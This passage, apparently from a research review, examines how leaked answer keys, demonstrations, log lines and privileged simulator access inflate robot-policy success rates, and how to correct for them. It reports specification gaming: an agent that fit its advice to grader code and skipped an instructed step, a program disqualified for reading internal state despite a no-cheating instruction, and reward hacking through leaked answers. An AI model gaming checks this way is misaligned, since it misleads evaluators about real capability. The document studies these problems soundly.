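| Describe first, then follow the frames | 88% / 90% | 56% / 70% | 6.7 points | 29.2 points |

The last two rows come from a separate run with a slightly different baseline. The warning worked best, but it also kept Gemini from benefiting from a true log. The longest prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy from 78% to 61% on clips showing a loss, even when the log line was neutral.

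The loss of help from true logs may matter less than it seems, because a model that ignored the video and copied the log would also gain a great deal from a true one. Zhao and Yang point out that their fixed lines only restated the two possible answers, so a model that ignored them was not necessarily discarding useful information. A real log might contain a force reading that no camera could supply, and in that case a general warning could do more harm.

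The study used invented logs, short clips and low-detail images, and it did not measure how the changed verdicts would affect a published success rate. Only one of the robot graders that Zhao and Yang cite receives text beyond the instruction, and that text is simulator state. The risk will grow if developers start giving graders their coding agents' status messages.

### How accurate VLM graders are without help

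How much reference material can mislead a grader depends partly on how well the grader can judge the video without it. Navasardyan and colleagues compared 13 VLM graders on *FailBench*, a collection of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on physical robots. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a grader accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Random guessing would score 0.50, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60.

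Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797 when a model first identified the part of the scene that would settle the outcome and the video was cropped to that area. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The model that chose the area did not know the outcome, so the crop could show the grader where to look without suggesting what it would find, whereas a demonstration frame does both.

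*FailBench* does not cover the newest models, and its figures may already be too low for some tasks. Its best result on clips from ArmnetBench, a set of recordings from low-cost tabletop arms, was 0.78. Chen reports 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra on a different sample from the same source, using only four frames per attempt.

Some graders often mark failed attempts as successes. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025) describes a system for generating robot training data that includes a VLM observer. In a test on 130 attempts, the observer marked 61 of 101 failures as successes, a false-acceptance rate of 60%, and accepted only 16 of 29 actual successes. Of the 77 attempts it accepted, 79% had failed. *RoboTwin 2.0* describes the observer as too quick to report errors, but these counts show the opposite, and Li and colleagues also interpret them this way. The observer also saw the robot's program, which states what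 the robot was supposed to do. That might have encouraged it to assume success, but there was no comparison without the program.

Li and colleagues also describe a much better grader, part of a system called Thea, which matched the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints. All of its errors were false acceptances. If a grader already tends to accept failures, adding a picture of a successful attempt to its prompt is particularly risky. The amount that false acceptances add to a reported success rate also depends on how often the policy actually fails.

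RoboJev is better still on robots it knows. Chen trained it on 52,598 recordings, including demonstrations and policy failures, and compared it with the model he had started from:

| Test recordings | RoboJev | Same model before robot training |
|---|---|---|
| 268 attempts by a familiar type of robot arm | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| The 80 of these on tasks missing from the training data | 92.5% | 91.3% |
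| 459 attempts in other labs or settings | 78.2% | 79.4% |

These are balanced accuracies. The training helped a lot when the tasks and surroundings were familiar, but the advantage shrank on new tasks and vanished in other labs. Chen also tested RoboJev on videos from hobbyists and other members of the public, where it was right on 126 of 135, excluding 65 videos whose outcome a person could not determine. He looked at the published test sets during development, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

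### Tuning a grader on demonstrations

Demonstrations can influence the grader without appearing in its prompt. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses them to find a better-worded instruction for a VLM grader. Li and colleagues summarise the result on one task, in which a robot arm has to pick up a can and put it in its place. With the ordinary instruction, the grader wrongly accepted 26.1% of the unsuccessful clips taken from demonstrations. With an instruction tuned on three demonstrations, it accepted none of them, but it recognised only 68.8% of the successful clips.

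If those rates held for new rollouts, a policy that succeeded half the time would get a reported success rate of about 34%, because the grader would be too strict. The larger problem is that the rates may not hold. The demonstration clips show competent people guiding the arm, and the failures among them are presumably moments when the task was still unfinished. A policy can fail in ways that no demonstrator would, such as knocking the can over and parking the gripper where it would normally finish. The 0% figure doesn't measure how the tuned grader would judge that rollout.

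Tuning is therefore a separate leak if the evaluator meant to give the grader only the key, because the wording carries information from the demonstrations. The same recordings then make the grader look reliable. Tuning could also favour some policies over others. A policy trained on the demonstrations will tend to move like the demonstrators, so a grader tuned to recognise their successes may recognise that policy's successes more easily than those of a coding agent that completes the task differently.

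Small changes in wording can have large effects even without tuning. Li and colleagues report a test in which GPT-5.1 scored robot recordings under several phrasings of the same instruction. When only the vocabulary changed, its verdict on the same recording switched between success and failure in 15.3% of cases. This rose to 30.0% when the rewrites switched between describing the action and describing the goal. A search over phrasings can exploit this variation, and three demonstrations are very little evidence for choosing among them.

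Li and colleagues also describe a coding agent that had to build its own success detector and tuned it using 16 episodes. The detector later reported 699 successes, 91% of which were wrong. The agent was practising rather than serving as an independent evaluator, but its results show how badly a check can fail outside the few episodes used to tune it.

Training a model's weights on robot recordings carries a similar risk. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five graders built for detecting robot failures with the general models they came from, and all five did worse on average across *FailBench*. One of them, Guardian, nearly matched its original model, at 0.627 to 0.629, but only because it did well on two sets of recordings from its own developers. Without those sets, it scored 0.596 and the original model scored 0.639. An evaluator can read a tuned instruction and notice if it mentions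 the right hand or the top drawer, but has to test a model to find such habits in its trained weights.

None of the experiments described here changes only whether a robot grader sees a demonstration while keeping the rollouts, the answer key and the wording fixed. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* comes closest because it compares its method with graders given no examples and graders given a few, but its figures for the can task reflect a rewritten instruction. Zhao and Yang's study tests something else. A demonstration might mislead a grader less than a log line would, because a log line is a claim about the rollout under review, while a demonstration only shows what success looked like on another occasion.

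Their design would adapt well to this question. For the mug, a researcher could grade the same recordings three times: with the key alone, with the key and the last frame of a demonstration, and with the key and an unrelated frame of the same size. The recordings should include failures where the drawer is empty but the final frame looks right, and successes that use a different drawer from the one in the demonstration. The failures would show whether the demonstration makes the grader too lenient, and the successes would show whether it makes the grader too strict. Averaging over both could hide large errors in opposite directions.

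## What happens when the policy or its developers see the key

A policy or the people building it can get information about a test at different times. During development, the developers or a coding agent can read the answer key and build the drawer tolerance into the program. During a rollout, the policy can read the mug's coordinates from the simulator instead of finding the mug with its cameras. A policy can also train on demonstrations so close to the test scenes that it can succeed by repeating them. Researchers have measured each of these effects, mostly in simulation. The effects differ in size and in how much they undermine the score.

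### Reading the criteria during development

Huang and colleagues tested whether an agent that reads the success criteria gets better at the task or only at passing the check. They used two language models. The actor, GPT-6 Astra, controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing short pieces of Python that called functions for seeing and moving. It stayed the same throughout and never saw the criteria. The learner, Claude Opus 5.5, studied recordings of the actor's rollouts and wrote a library of reusable code and advice for the actor. For each task, the learner revised the library five times, each after a batch of rollouts on the same five practice layouts. The researchers then froze the library and ran the actor with it on 20 layouts that the learner had never seen.

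The experiment compares two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the learner gets the recordings and a verdict of success or failure for each rollout. In the other, it also gets the source code of the criteria, a score and a list of the stages the robot passed.

The researchers used 25 of the 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. Before seeing any results, they compared each task's criteria with its instruction. The two agreed on nine tasks and disagreed on 16. Some criteria included a count or an order that the instruction left out, some set a tolerance tighter than the wording suggested, and some contained bugs. Other benchmarks have the same problem. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from the OpenRUA system, in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted.

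| Tasks | No library | Library from verdicts alone | Library from verdicts and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 whose criteria match the instruction | 53.3% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 whose criteria disagree with it | 8.4% | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| All 25 | 24.6% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

Reading the criteria did not help on tasks where they matched the instruction. The whole advantage came from the other 16 tasks, and it depended on whether failed rollouts revealed the hidden rule. In a tower-building task, the blocks left over at the end showed the learner what was missing, and both libraries succeeded on all 20 layouts. In press_by_number, failed rollouts do not reveal the hidden rule of two blue presses, and the learner that saw only verdicts never worked it out.

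### The same rollouts under different criteria

The learner with the criteria led by 51.6% to 27.8%, but this could still mean that it had understood the tasks better. To check, Huang and colleagues rewrote the criteria for the 16 tasks to test only what the instruction asked for. In press_by_number, for example, the new version requires the right number of presses on each red button, in any order, and then one press of the blue button. They scored the same rollouts with both versions. Under the rewritten criteria, the library built from verdicts and criteria scored 45.0%, and the library built from verdicts alone scored 47.2%.

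This design separates skill from knowledge of the grader. The actor, its functions, the practice layouts and the number of revisions are the same in both conditions, so the only planned difference is what the learner read. The same recordings are scored under both versions of the criteria, so a change in the score between versions cannot come from the robot's behaviour. If reading the criteria had made the robot better at the instructed tasks, it should have kept its lead when the criteria changed.

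The effect was most extreme in press_by_number. With the library written from the criteria, the robot passed all 20 rollouts under the original version and none under the rewritten one, because it pressed the blue button twice. With the other library, it passed none under the original version and 19 under the rewritten one. In a sweeping task, the instruction is to pick up a broom. The learner that read the code noticed that the criteria did not require this and advised the actor to leave the broom alone and carry the blocks to the dustpan by hand.

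Under the original criteria, the library written from the criteria was ahead by 76 successes out of 320, and under the rewritten ones it was behind by 7. Three tasks account for most of that change of 83 successes: press_by_number contributes 39, and a task with mahjong tiles and a block-swapping task together contribute 34. Without press_by_number, the library written from the criteria would be slightly ahead under the rewritten criteria, by 48% to 44%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of the lead came from knowledge of the grader, but not that reading the criteria made the robot worse at these tasks.

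One objection is that the researchers wrote the new criteria themselves and could have favoured one side. They set the rewriting rules in advance and checked by hand every rollout whose verdict changed, but nobody outside the team has reviewed the new criteria, which cover only one benchmark. Another objection is that some of what the learner read was legitimate task information, such as which way up the pens should go in a pen holder. Huang and colleagues accept this and argue that such information belongs in the instruction, where every policy can use it.

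They also ran the reverse experiment on ten of the tasks, with a learner that read the rewritten criteria. Its library scored 65.0% under those criteria and 13.5% under the original ones. On the same tasks, the library written from the original criteria dropped from 57.0% to 45.0% under the rewritten ones. The two drops are not directly comparable, because the rewriting mostly removed requirements, so the original criteria include rules that the learner reading the rewritten ones never saw. In a pouring task, for instance, the actor no longer set the bottle upright afterwards, so it passed 19 of 20 rollouts under the rewritten criteria and none under the original ones. A learner still fits the criteria it reads when they are better, but fitting them does less harm.

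### Results on other tasks

If reading the criteria had taught the learner something general about handling objects, its advice should also help with other tasks. To test this, Huang and colleagues condensed the libraries from ten tasks into one general library for each kind of feedback and tried these general libraries on new tasks.

| Test tasks | No library | Library from verdicts alone | Library from verdicts and criteria |
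|---|---|---|---|
| Ten other RoboDojo tasks | 65 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 71 of 200 |
| Six tasks from LIBERO-PRO | 45 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Ten kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 | 22 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

The lead from reading the criteria did not reappear anywhere. On the RoboDojo tasks, the library written from verdicts alone had nine more successes, but this is weak evidence that it was the better library. Two tasks account for the whole net difference, and the researchers condensed each library only once, so they do not know how much the results would vary between runs. The setup favored the library written from the criteria, because the model that condensed it had instructions to drop rules that only described how a task was judged.

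The written advice may explain why one library might carry over better. In the ten source libraries, the learner with the criteria cited the criteria code in 19 of its 55 pieces of advice. Both learners had also seen the gripper close on nothing. The learner without the criteria traced this failure to the gripper being half closed as it descended, and wrote a rule to open it fully. The other learner recorded the symptom and kept a formula that left the gripper partly closed. On the ten other RoboDojo tasks, the gripper missed the object in 28% of grasps that began half open and 3% of those that began fully open. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Huang and colleagues did not remove individual rules to test their effect.

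Their comparison covers only the two extremes. Many published systems give an agent something in between, such as a description of the rules or a table of points. Li and colleagues note that papers rarely report how much of the grader the agent could see. Restricting access to the files does not always control what the agent learns. RoboDojo's website publishes part of its rules, including the button order in press_by_number. According to Huang and colleagues, *HexaShell* took its task recipes from that website, although its sandbox keeps the agent away from the task code.

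### Practising against the test

Developers can also tune a policy to a grader without reading its criteria, if they can run the grader often enough to learn what passes. In one part of *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents that do robot engineering, the agents had four hours to train a robot policy and could have an evaluation service score up to 20,000 practice episodes during that time. The practice scores helped, as the submitted policy beat the agent's first practice score in 29 of 36 sessions.

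When the official test used the tasks that the agents had been practising, the practice and official scores were within five points of each other. When the official test added disturbances that the agents had never seen, the official score was 19 points below the practice score on LIBERO tasks and 41 points below it on RoboTwin tasks. Some agents invented their own disturbances to practise with, but none closed the gap.

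This was not leakage, because the benchmark offered the service to every agent. The disturbances make the tasks harder for any policy, and the agents had tuned their policies to undisturbed scenes. Both could have contributed to the drop, and *RLE-Bench* does not separate their effects. Still, a developer who published the practice score as a measure of robustness would overstate the result by 19 or 41 points.

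Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, measured one small part of this effect. They trained a policy on each of LIBERO's four task suites, saved several versions during training, and reported the one that scored best on the test. LIBERO has no separate set of episodes for making this choice, so anyone who submits a result can do the same. The best versions averaged 97.6% and the last saved versions averaged 95.1%, so choosing by test score added about two and a half points with no change to the training. That gain is large on a benchmark where the best published results on three of the four suites are at least 99.5%. Working from published averages, Jiang and colleagues could confirm statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed improvements over the previous best on LIBERO.

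People can pass on what they learn from a test in a few sentences. In a pilot with at most ten tries per task, Tsui and colleagues' coding agent failed 35 of LIBERO's 120 tasks. With no limit on tries, it solved 17 of those 35. The researchers then watched videos of its attempts and added tips to the prompt, such as keeping the gripper high while moving, and the agent solved 21 of the 35. On the ManiSkill3 benchmark, the same tips lowered its success rate from 85.7% to 81.4%. Four extra tasks is a small gain, and readers can discount it because Tsui and colleagues report the scores with and without the tips. If they had reported only the higher score, readers could not have known that part of it came from people studying the agent's failures on the benchmark.

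### Reading privileged information during a rollout

A policy that has never seen the key can still gain from facts that a deployed robot would not have. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much access to such facts helps coding agents. Their benchmark contains 1,156 simulated tasks, including the RoboARC puzzles, and they ran eight agents on a core set of 456 hard tasks.

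The privileged setting gives the agent the same full access and unlimited restarts as in RoboARC. The standard setting limits it to the robot's sensors, with no restarts unless the task allows a fixed number. With privileged access, the agent usually submits a finished series of movements, which a separate program replays and checks. The starting scene, success rule and time limit are the same in both settings. On the 391 core tasks that have both versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with privileged access and 30% without. Kimi 3.1 Pro, a weaker agent, solved 38% with it and 9% without.

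Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra each kind of access separately. Unlimited restarts helped more than exact object positions, and both together closed most of the gap. At stages that require precision, restarts helped but exact positions alone did not. This is probably because exact positions are not enough to predict how a peg will behave when it touches the rim of a hole, which the agent can learn by trying.

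Ma and colleagues found something similar with five kitchen tasks in *RLE-Bench*. Most models did better when given exact object positions and extra tools for seeing and grasping, but GPT-6 Astra gained little and sometimes did worse. For the strongest agents, a hidden way to restart a rollout could therefore inflate a score more than a leaked file of coordinates, and an evaluator who checks only which files the agent opened would miss the restarts.

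The researchers disclose the privileged access, so the difference between 77% and 30%, like the difference between RoboARC's two figures, is not leakage. They use the privileged setting to estimate an upper limit and to generate training data. It tests whether an agent can find movements that complete a task when it has full information and can keep trying, while the standard setting tests whether the agent can do the task from sensor readings, usually in a single attempt. The upper limit is approximate, because agents sometimes fail a task in the privileged setting that they solve in the standard one.

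Disclosing what information a system used only helps if the disclosure accompanies the system's score. Tsui and colleagues disclosed that their agent, which scored 84.9% on LIBERO, used exact object positions. Their results table also includes a neural network that worked from camera images and scored 86.0%. They explain that the two systems had different information and that the comparison only provides context. Repeating the two scores without that explanation would suggest that the agent was nearly as good at the same test.

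The researchers disqualified one of the two programs for accessing internal state, which shows that leakage depends on how a program gets information as well as on what the information is. The agent could read exact object positions through the simulator's observation function, but this program used a method the researchers had not allowed, even though the prompt told the agent not to cheat. Counting both disqualified programs would have raised the agent's score on that benchmark from 96% to 100%. The automated review that flagged them looked for coordinates copied from the simulator, exhaustive searches and solutions that bypassed the intended task.

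Answers can leak in the same ways to agents that do not control robots. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams across 147 environments, including ones for building software and analysing data. They audited these for ways the model could earn reward without doing the work, including leaked reference answers, solutions it could recover from its surroundings, and lookup tables. Such leaks are more serious in training than in a single test, because rewarding a model for using a leaked answer can teach it to look for one again. Teams add to the risk because each agent in *Avalon-M1* can read its teammates' full records, so an answer that one agent finds is available to up to eight others.

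*Avalon-M1* is relevant to robot evaluations because they now use similar infrastructure. *Embodied First Exam* and *RLE-Bench* both run their tasks in Harbor, a framework for testing agents in software containers. When Wang and colleagues adapted older robot benchmarks for Harbor, they deleted the benchmarks' expert policies and demonstrations so that an agent could not copy a known solution. However, *Avalon-M1* is not a robot study and does not estimate how often robot benchmarks leak.

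### Training on demonstrations close to the test

Most robot policies are supposed to learn from demonstrations. But a policy's score can depend heavily on how closely those demonstrations match the test, and the score alone does not show this.

Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately limited policy to test what a high LIBERO score requires. It has 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a widely cited policy, and was not pretrained on large robot datasets. It has no language encoder, so it cannot read instructions. Instead, it receives the task's number and looks up a code it learned for that task in training.

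| LIBERO suite | Small policy | OpenVLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

The small policy's figures come from its best saved version, so they slightly overstate its performance. Still, LIBERO was meant to test whether a robot can follow instructions, and a policy that cannot read scored about 99% on three of its four suites. This was within the rules, because LIBERO publishes its instructions and supplies demonstrations of the same tasks. Jiang and colleagues compare the policy to someone who passes a written driving test by memorising the answer key. They add that other people who pass may still be good drivers, so the result does not show that other high-scoring policies lack the skill. The shortcut worked less well on two other benchmarks.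 The same approach scored 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best published result was 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79.2%.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether policies memorise the exact starting positions in the LIBERO benchmark. They drew new starting positions from the same generator and ran three published policies 10,000 times each. The policies' success rates changed by less than one percentage point, so they either had not memorised individual test scenes or gained almost nothing from doing so.

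Policies showed a broader kind of fitting on another benchmark, CALVIN. Its training recordings show blocks in many positions, but its standard test always starts them in the same ones. The researchers moved the blocks to other positions within the range covered in training. A policy called X-VLA then completed an average of 3.14 out of five tasks in a row, down from 4.17, and two other policies also got worse. These policies seem to have specialised in the narrow conditions of the test. Fresh scenes from the same generator would not reveal this, because they share those conditions.

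Jiang and colleagues then tested an extreme case of this overlap in SimplerEnv, a simulated test of policies that normally learn from recordings of real robots. They trained a separate policy with 22 million parameters for each of the four tasks, using 120 scripted demonstrations per task. They recorded the demonstrations in the simulator, with each object within a few millimetres of a test position and turned by up to 15 degrees. The four small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 episodes, compared with 92 for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters. A high score on SimplerEnv therefore doesn't necessarily show that a policy can cope with the change from real images to simulated ones.

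The researchers had corrected their demonstration generator to get a high score, so 91 out of 96 is not a fair estimate of how well such policies generally do. It does show that a policy can match the score without any transfer from real images. SimplerEnv sets no limits on training data, so this was within the rules, and a reader who saw only the two scores could not tell which policy had transferred from real images.

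### When overlap is legitimate

Overlap is not a problem if the claim is only about familiar tasks. A company whose robot will do the same five jobs at the same bench wants to know how well it does those jobs, and should train it on demonstrations of them. Even the millimetre-accurate demonstrations for SimplerEnv would be sensible training data for a robot that only operated in those scenes.

The score misleads when people take it as evidence of something wider. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDemo*, show how large the difference can be. Their policy watches a video of a demonstration before it acts. They trained it on 45 simulated tasks and tested it on five of those and on five others that they had left out, providing a human demonstration each time. They report the two scores separately, alongside those of other policies:

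| Policy | Five familiar tasks | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDemo | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5 | 82.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 74.5% | 5.5% |
| Zero-WAM | 68.0% | 22.0% |

RoboDemo did best of the four on familiar tasks and Zero-WAM did worst, but Zero-WAM succeeded about twice as often as RoboDemo on new tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Zero-WAM had already been trained on a large set of paired human and robot recordings. RoboDemo's 11.5% success rate also comes mostly from one task. Of its 23 successes in 200 rollouts, 19 were at folding a box, and the other four tasks had 4 successes in 160 rollouts.

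Another version of RoboDemo uses a suitable robot recording from its training data as a guide instead of a human video. After training on 15 tasks, it succeeded in 90.0% of rollouts on the five familiar ones, compared with 89.5% for the version with human videos. During training, the researchers prevented it from picking the episode it was learning to reproduce, which would have shown it the answer. In the test, it still picks recordings from its training data, so the 90.0% measures performance on tasks for which it already has examples.

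Jiang and colleagues propose that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require developers to report how similar it is to the test. For the mug task, a developer would have to report that the training demonstrations and the test scenes use the same cabinet in the same position. The success rate would support the claim that the robot can put a mug away in that cabinet. The developer would need to test the robot with other cabinets to claim that it can put a mug away in other kitchens.

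## How much leakage can raise a reported success rate

Most of the leaks described so far raise a score either by making the grader pass more failed rollouts or by making the robot do better on the test than it would elsewhere. A short formula gives the size of each effect and shows when an evaluator can correct for it.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let p be the policy's true success rate on the test, meaning the share of rollouts in which the robot did what the instruction asked. The grader accepts a share s of these successes. It also accepts a share f of the failures, so f is the false-acceptance rate. It counts a drawer left open as a false acceptance whether the grader misread the video or the key was too loose. Out of N rollouts, the grader accepts s·pN successes and f·(1 − p)N failures. Dividing the total by N gives the reported rate:

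q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Among the accepted rollouts, the share that failed is (1 − p)·f / q.

Suppose the mug robot makes 1,000 attempts and truly succeeds in 40% of them. The grader accepts 95% of the successes. Then someone adds a demonstration frame to the grader's prompt, and the false-acceptance rate rises from 5% to 30%.

| | f = 0.05 | f = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted, out of 400 | 380 | 380 |
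| Failures accepted, out of 600 | 30 | 180 |
| Reported success rate | 41% | 56% |
| Share of accepted rollouts that failed | 7% | 32% |

The reported rate goes up by (1 − p) times the rise in f, so the worst policies gain the most. The same leak would lift a policy that succeeds 10% of the time from a reported 14% to 36.5%, and about three quarters of its accepted rollouts would be failures. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would go from a reported 86% to 88.5%. A leak can therefore be present even when the reported rate is below the true rate, as it is here because rejected successes still outnumber accepted failures.

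Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, publish enough counts to check the formula. They present a world model, which is a system that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and a video classifier that grades the results. They tested the classifier on 500 attempts at LIBERO tasks whose outcomes the simulator had recorded. It accepted 268 of 276 successes and 24 of 224 failures, so s was 97.1% and f was 10.7%. The formula gives

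0.552 × 0.971 + 0.448 × 0.107 = 0.584,

which is the 58.4% that Liu and colleagues report, against a true rate of 55.2%.

The match has to be exact because every number comes from the same table of counts. The classifier got 32 verdicts wrong, but its 8 missed successes cancelled 8 of its 24 false acceptances, so the reported rate was too high by only 16 rollouts in 500, or 3.2 points. That bias is specific to a test in which about half the attempts succeed. With the same error rates, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would have a reported rate of 19%, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would have a reported rate of 88%.

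### Leaks that change f and leaks that change p

Reference material in the grader's prompt mainly changes f, but it can also lower s if the grader starts rejecting successes that look unfamiliar. Zhao and Yang measured a 35-point effect from a false log line with GPT-6.1 Sol. If f rose by that much in the mug test, the reported rate would rise by 0.6 × 35 = 21 points. This estimate is rough because their clips showed a robot making or losing progress on a task rather than finishing it.

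A leak on the policy side can raise f without any change to the grader, because f depends on how the particular policy fails. The coding agent that knows the tolerance and leaves the drawer jammed still fails, but in a way the grader accepts. Huang and colleagues' button task is the extreme case. If their rewritten criteria define success, the library written from the original criteria has p = 0, f = 1 and a reported rate of 100%.

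Other leaks raise p only on the test. Suppose the policy finds a file with the mug's coordinates and its success rate on the test goes from 40% to 70%. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the reported rate goes from 41% to 68%, and the verdicts are as accurate as before. The share of accepted rollouts that failed drops from 7% to 2%, so anyone who re-watches them will find fewer mistakes than before the leak. But the robot will still succeed only 40% of the time in a kitchen where no file lists the coordinates. Hidden restarts and training demonstrations recorded in the test scenes have the same effect.

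### When the weaker policy wins

If two policies have the same s and f, the gap between their reported rates is (s − f) times the true gap. The better policy still has the higher reported rate as long as s is larger than f, but its lead shrinks. At s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, a true lead of 10 points becomes 6.5.

Liu and colleagues saw this kind of compression when they tested several saved versions of a policy inside world models. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, so the versions looked more alike than they were. They note that a world model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can overestimate success once a policy departs from those demonstrations. The generated video then shows the task succeeding where the robot would have failed, and a better grader would not correct that error.

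The order can reverse if f differs between the policies. Suppose one policy learned from the demonstrations and succeeds 40% of the time. When it fails, it often closes an empty drawer and parks its arm just where the demonstrators did, and the grader accepts 40% of these failures. A second policy succeeds 50% of the time but fails by stopping with the mug still in its gripper, which the grader accepts only 5% of the time. With s = 0.95 for both, the reported rates are

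0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.62 for the first policy, and

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.50 for the second.

The weaker policy wins by 12 points. It would have taken the lead at any false-acceptance rate above 20%.

A reversal like this has happened with language models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a grader model scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen).

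Evaluators often defend an automatic evaluation by showing that its scores correlate with real results. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much a team could still lose by using such scores to choose a policy for each task. None of the 51 correlations in eleven robot-evaluation papers guarantees a choice within five points of the best one. Even the highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points, and a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing once there are 15 or more policies. This is partly because scores can correlate well with real results just by separating easy tasks from hard ones, without distinguishing the policies.

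These are worst cases, and Viola also shows that the expected loss is much smaller when the errors are small and random. But a leak that favours one policy is not a random error, so a high correlation gives little reassurance when such a leak is possible.

### Correcting the rate

An evaluator who knows s and f can work backwards. Since q = f + p(s − f),

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models. In the mug example, the formula converts the reported 56% back to (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 40%.

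This correction works only with the false-acceptance rate, f, that applies after the leak. If the evaluator measured f before the leak and still uses 0.05, the corrected success rate is (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 57%, which is slightly less accurate than the uncorrected 56% but looks more trustworthy.

The correction is also unreliable when s is close to f, because it multiplies any error in q by 1/(s − f). The observer in *RoboTwin 2.0* accepted failures slightly more often than successes, so s − f was about −0.05, and a one-point change in the reported rate would move the corrected rate by 19 points. Verdicts like these contain almost no information about success, so no formula can recover the true rate from them.

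A grader's error rates on one set of rollouts may not apply to another. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which one grader's accuracy differed by eight points between videos from a world model and recordings of the same tasks. They also argue that evaluators need to recompute a correction after retraining a policy, since the new version may fail in different ways.

A leak does the most damage when it affects the policies unequally. Suppose the evaluator in the two-policy example checks every failure by hand but pools the results. The first policy has 240 false acceptances in 600 failures and the second has 25 in 500, so the pooled rate is 24%. Applying that rate to both policies gives corrected success rates of 52.6% and 37.4%, but the true rates are 40% and 50%. The correction widens the worse policy's lead from about 12 points to about 15.

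Fiedler found the same thing with the biology questions. Using one set of error rates for both models widened the false gap from 12.7 points to 33.0. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 63.5 points worse to 52.8 points better. On maths questions, the grader's quality was similar for the two models, but the shared correction still turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into an apparent deficit of 8.9.

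If the policy has read the mug's coordinates, the correction doesn't help, even with exact error rates. It returns 70%, which is the policy's true success rate on the test but not in any other kitchen.

### A corrected estimate from a few human labels

An evaluator can ask people to label a random sample of the same policy's rollouts instead of relying on old error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate s and f, and gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the small labelled set and the test itself.

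A related method estimates the grader's average error directly. Let gᵢ be the grader's verdict on rollout i and yᵢ the human's, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the grader judges all N rollouts and people label n of them, chosen at random, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ),

where the first sum covers every rollout and the second only the labelled ones.

Suppose people label 100 of the 1,000 mug rollouts after the leak. They find 18 false acceptances and 2 successes that the grader missed, so the grader overstates the success rate by 16 points on this sample. The corrected estimate is 56% − 16% = 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 48%. The 100 labels alone would have given about 30% to 50%, so the grader's verdicts on the other 900 rollouts narrow the interval only slightly. With the original false-acceptance rate of 5%, the interval would have been about 35%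 to 45%, so the leak makes the estimate less precise even after the labels have removed the bias.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, known as prediction-powered inference, on a physical robot. They used simulated attempts in place of the grader's verdicts and real attempts in place of the human labels. The policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to estimate its average score across many kinds of object. For each real object, they averaged partial-credit scores from five starting positions and paired the result with simulations of the same object and positions.

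With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations, the 90% interval was 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The simulations saved more than a quarter of the real trials otherwise needed for the same width. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. With that policy limited to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help.

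These savings are modest, and the better reason to use the method is that it measures the grader's error on the policy being evaluated. It requires a random sample of both accepted and rejected rollouts, and separate labels for each policy in a comparison. It can also work poorly when the grader is very inaccurate. On the biology questions, Fiedler found that a refined version correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

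### Choosing the best of many evaluations

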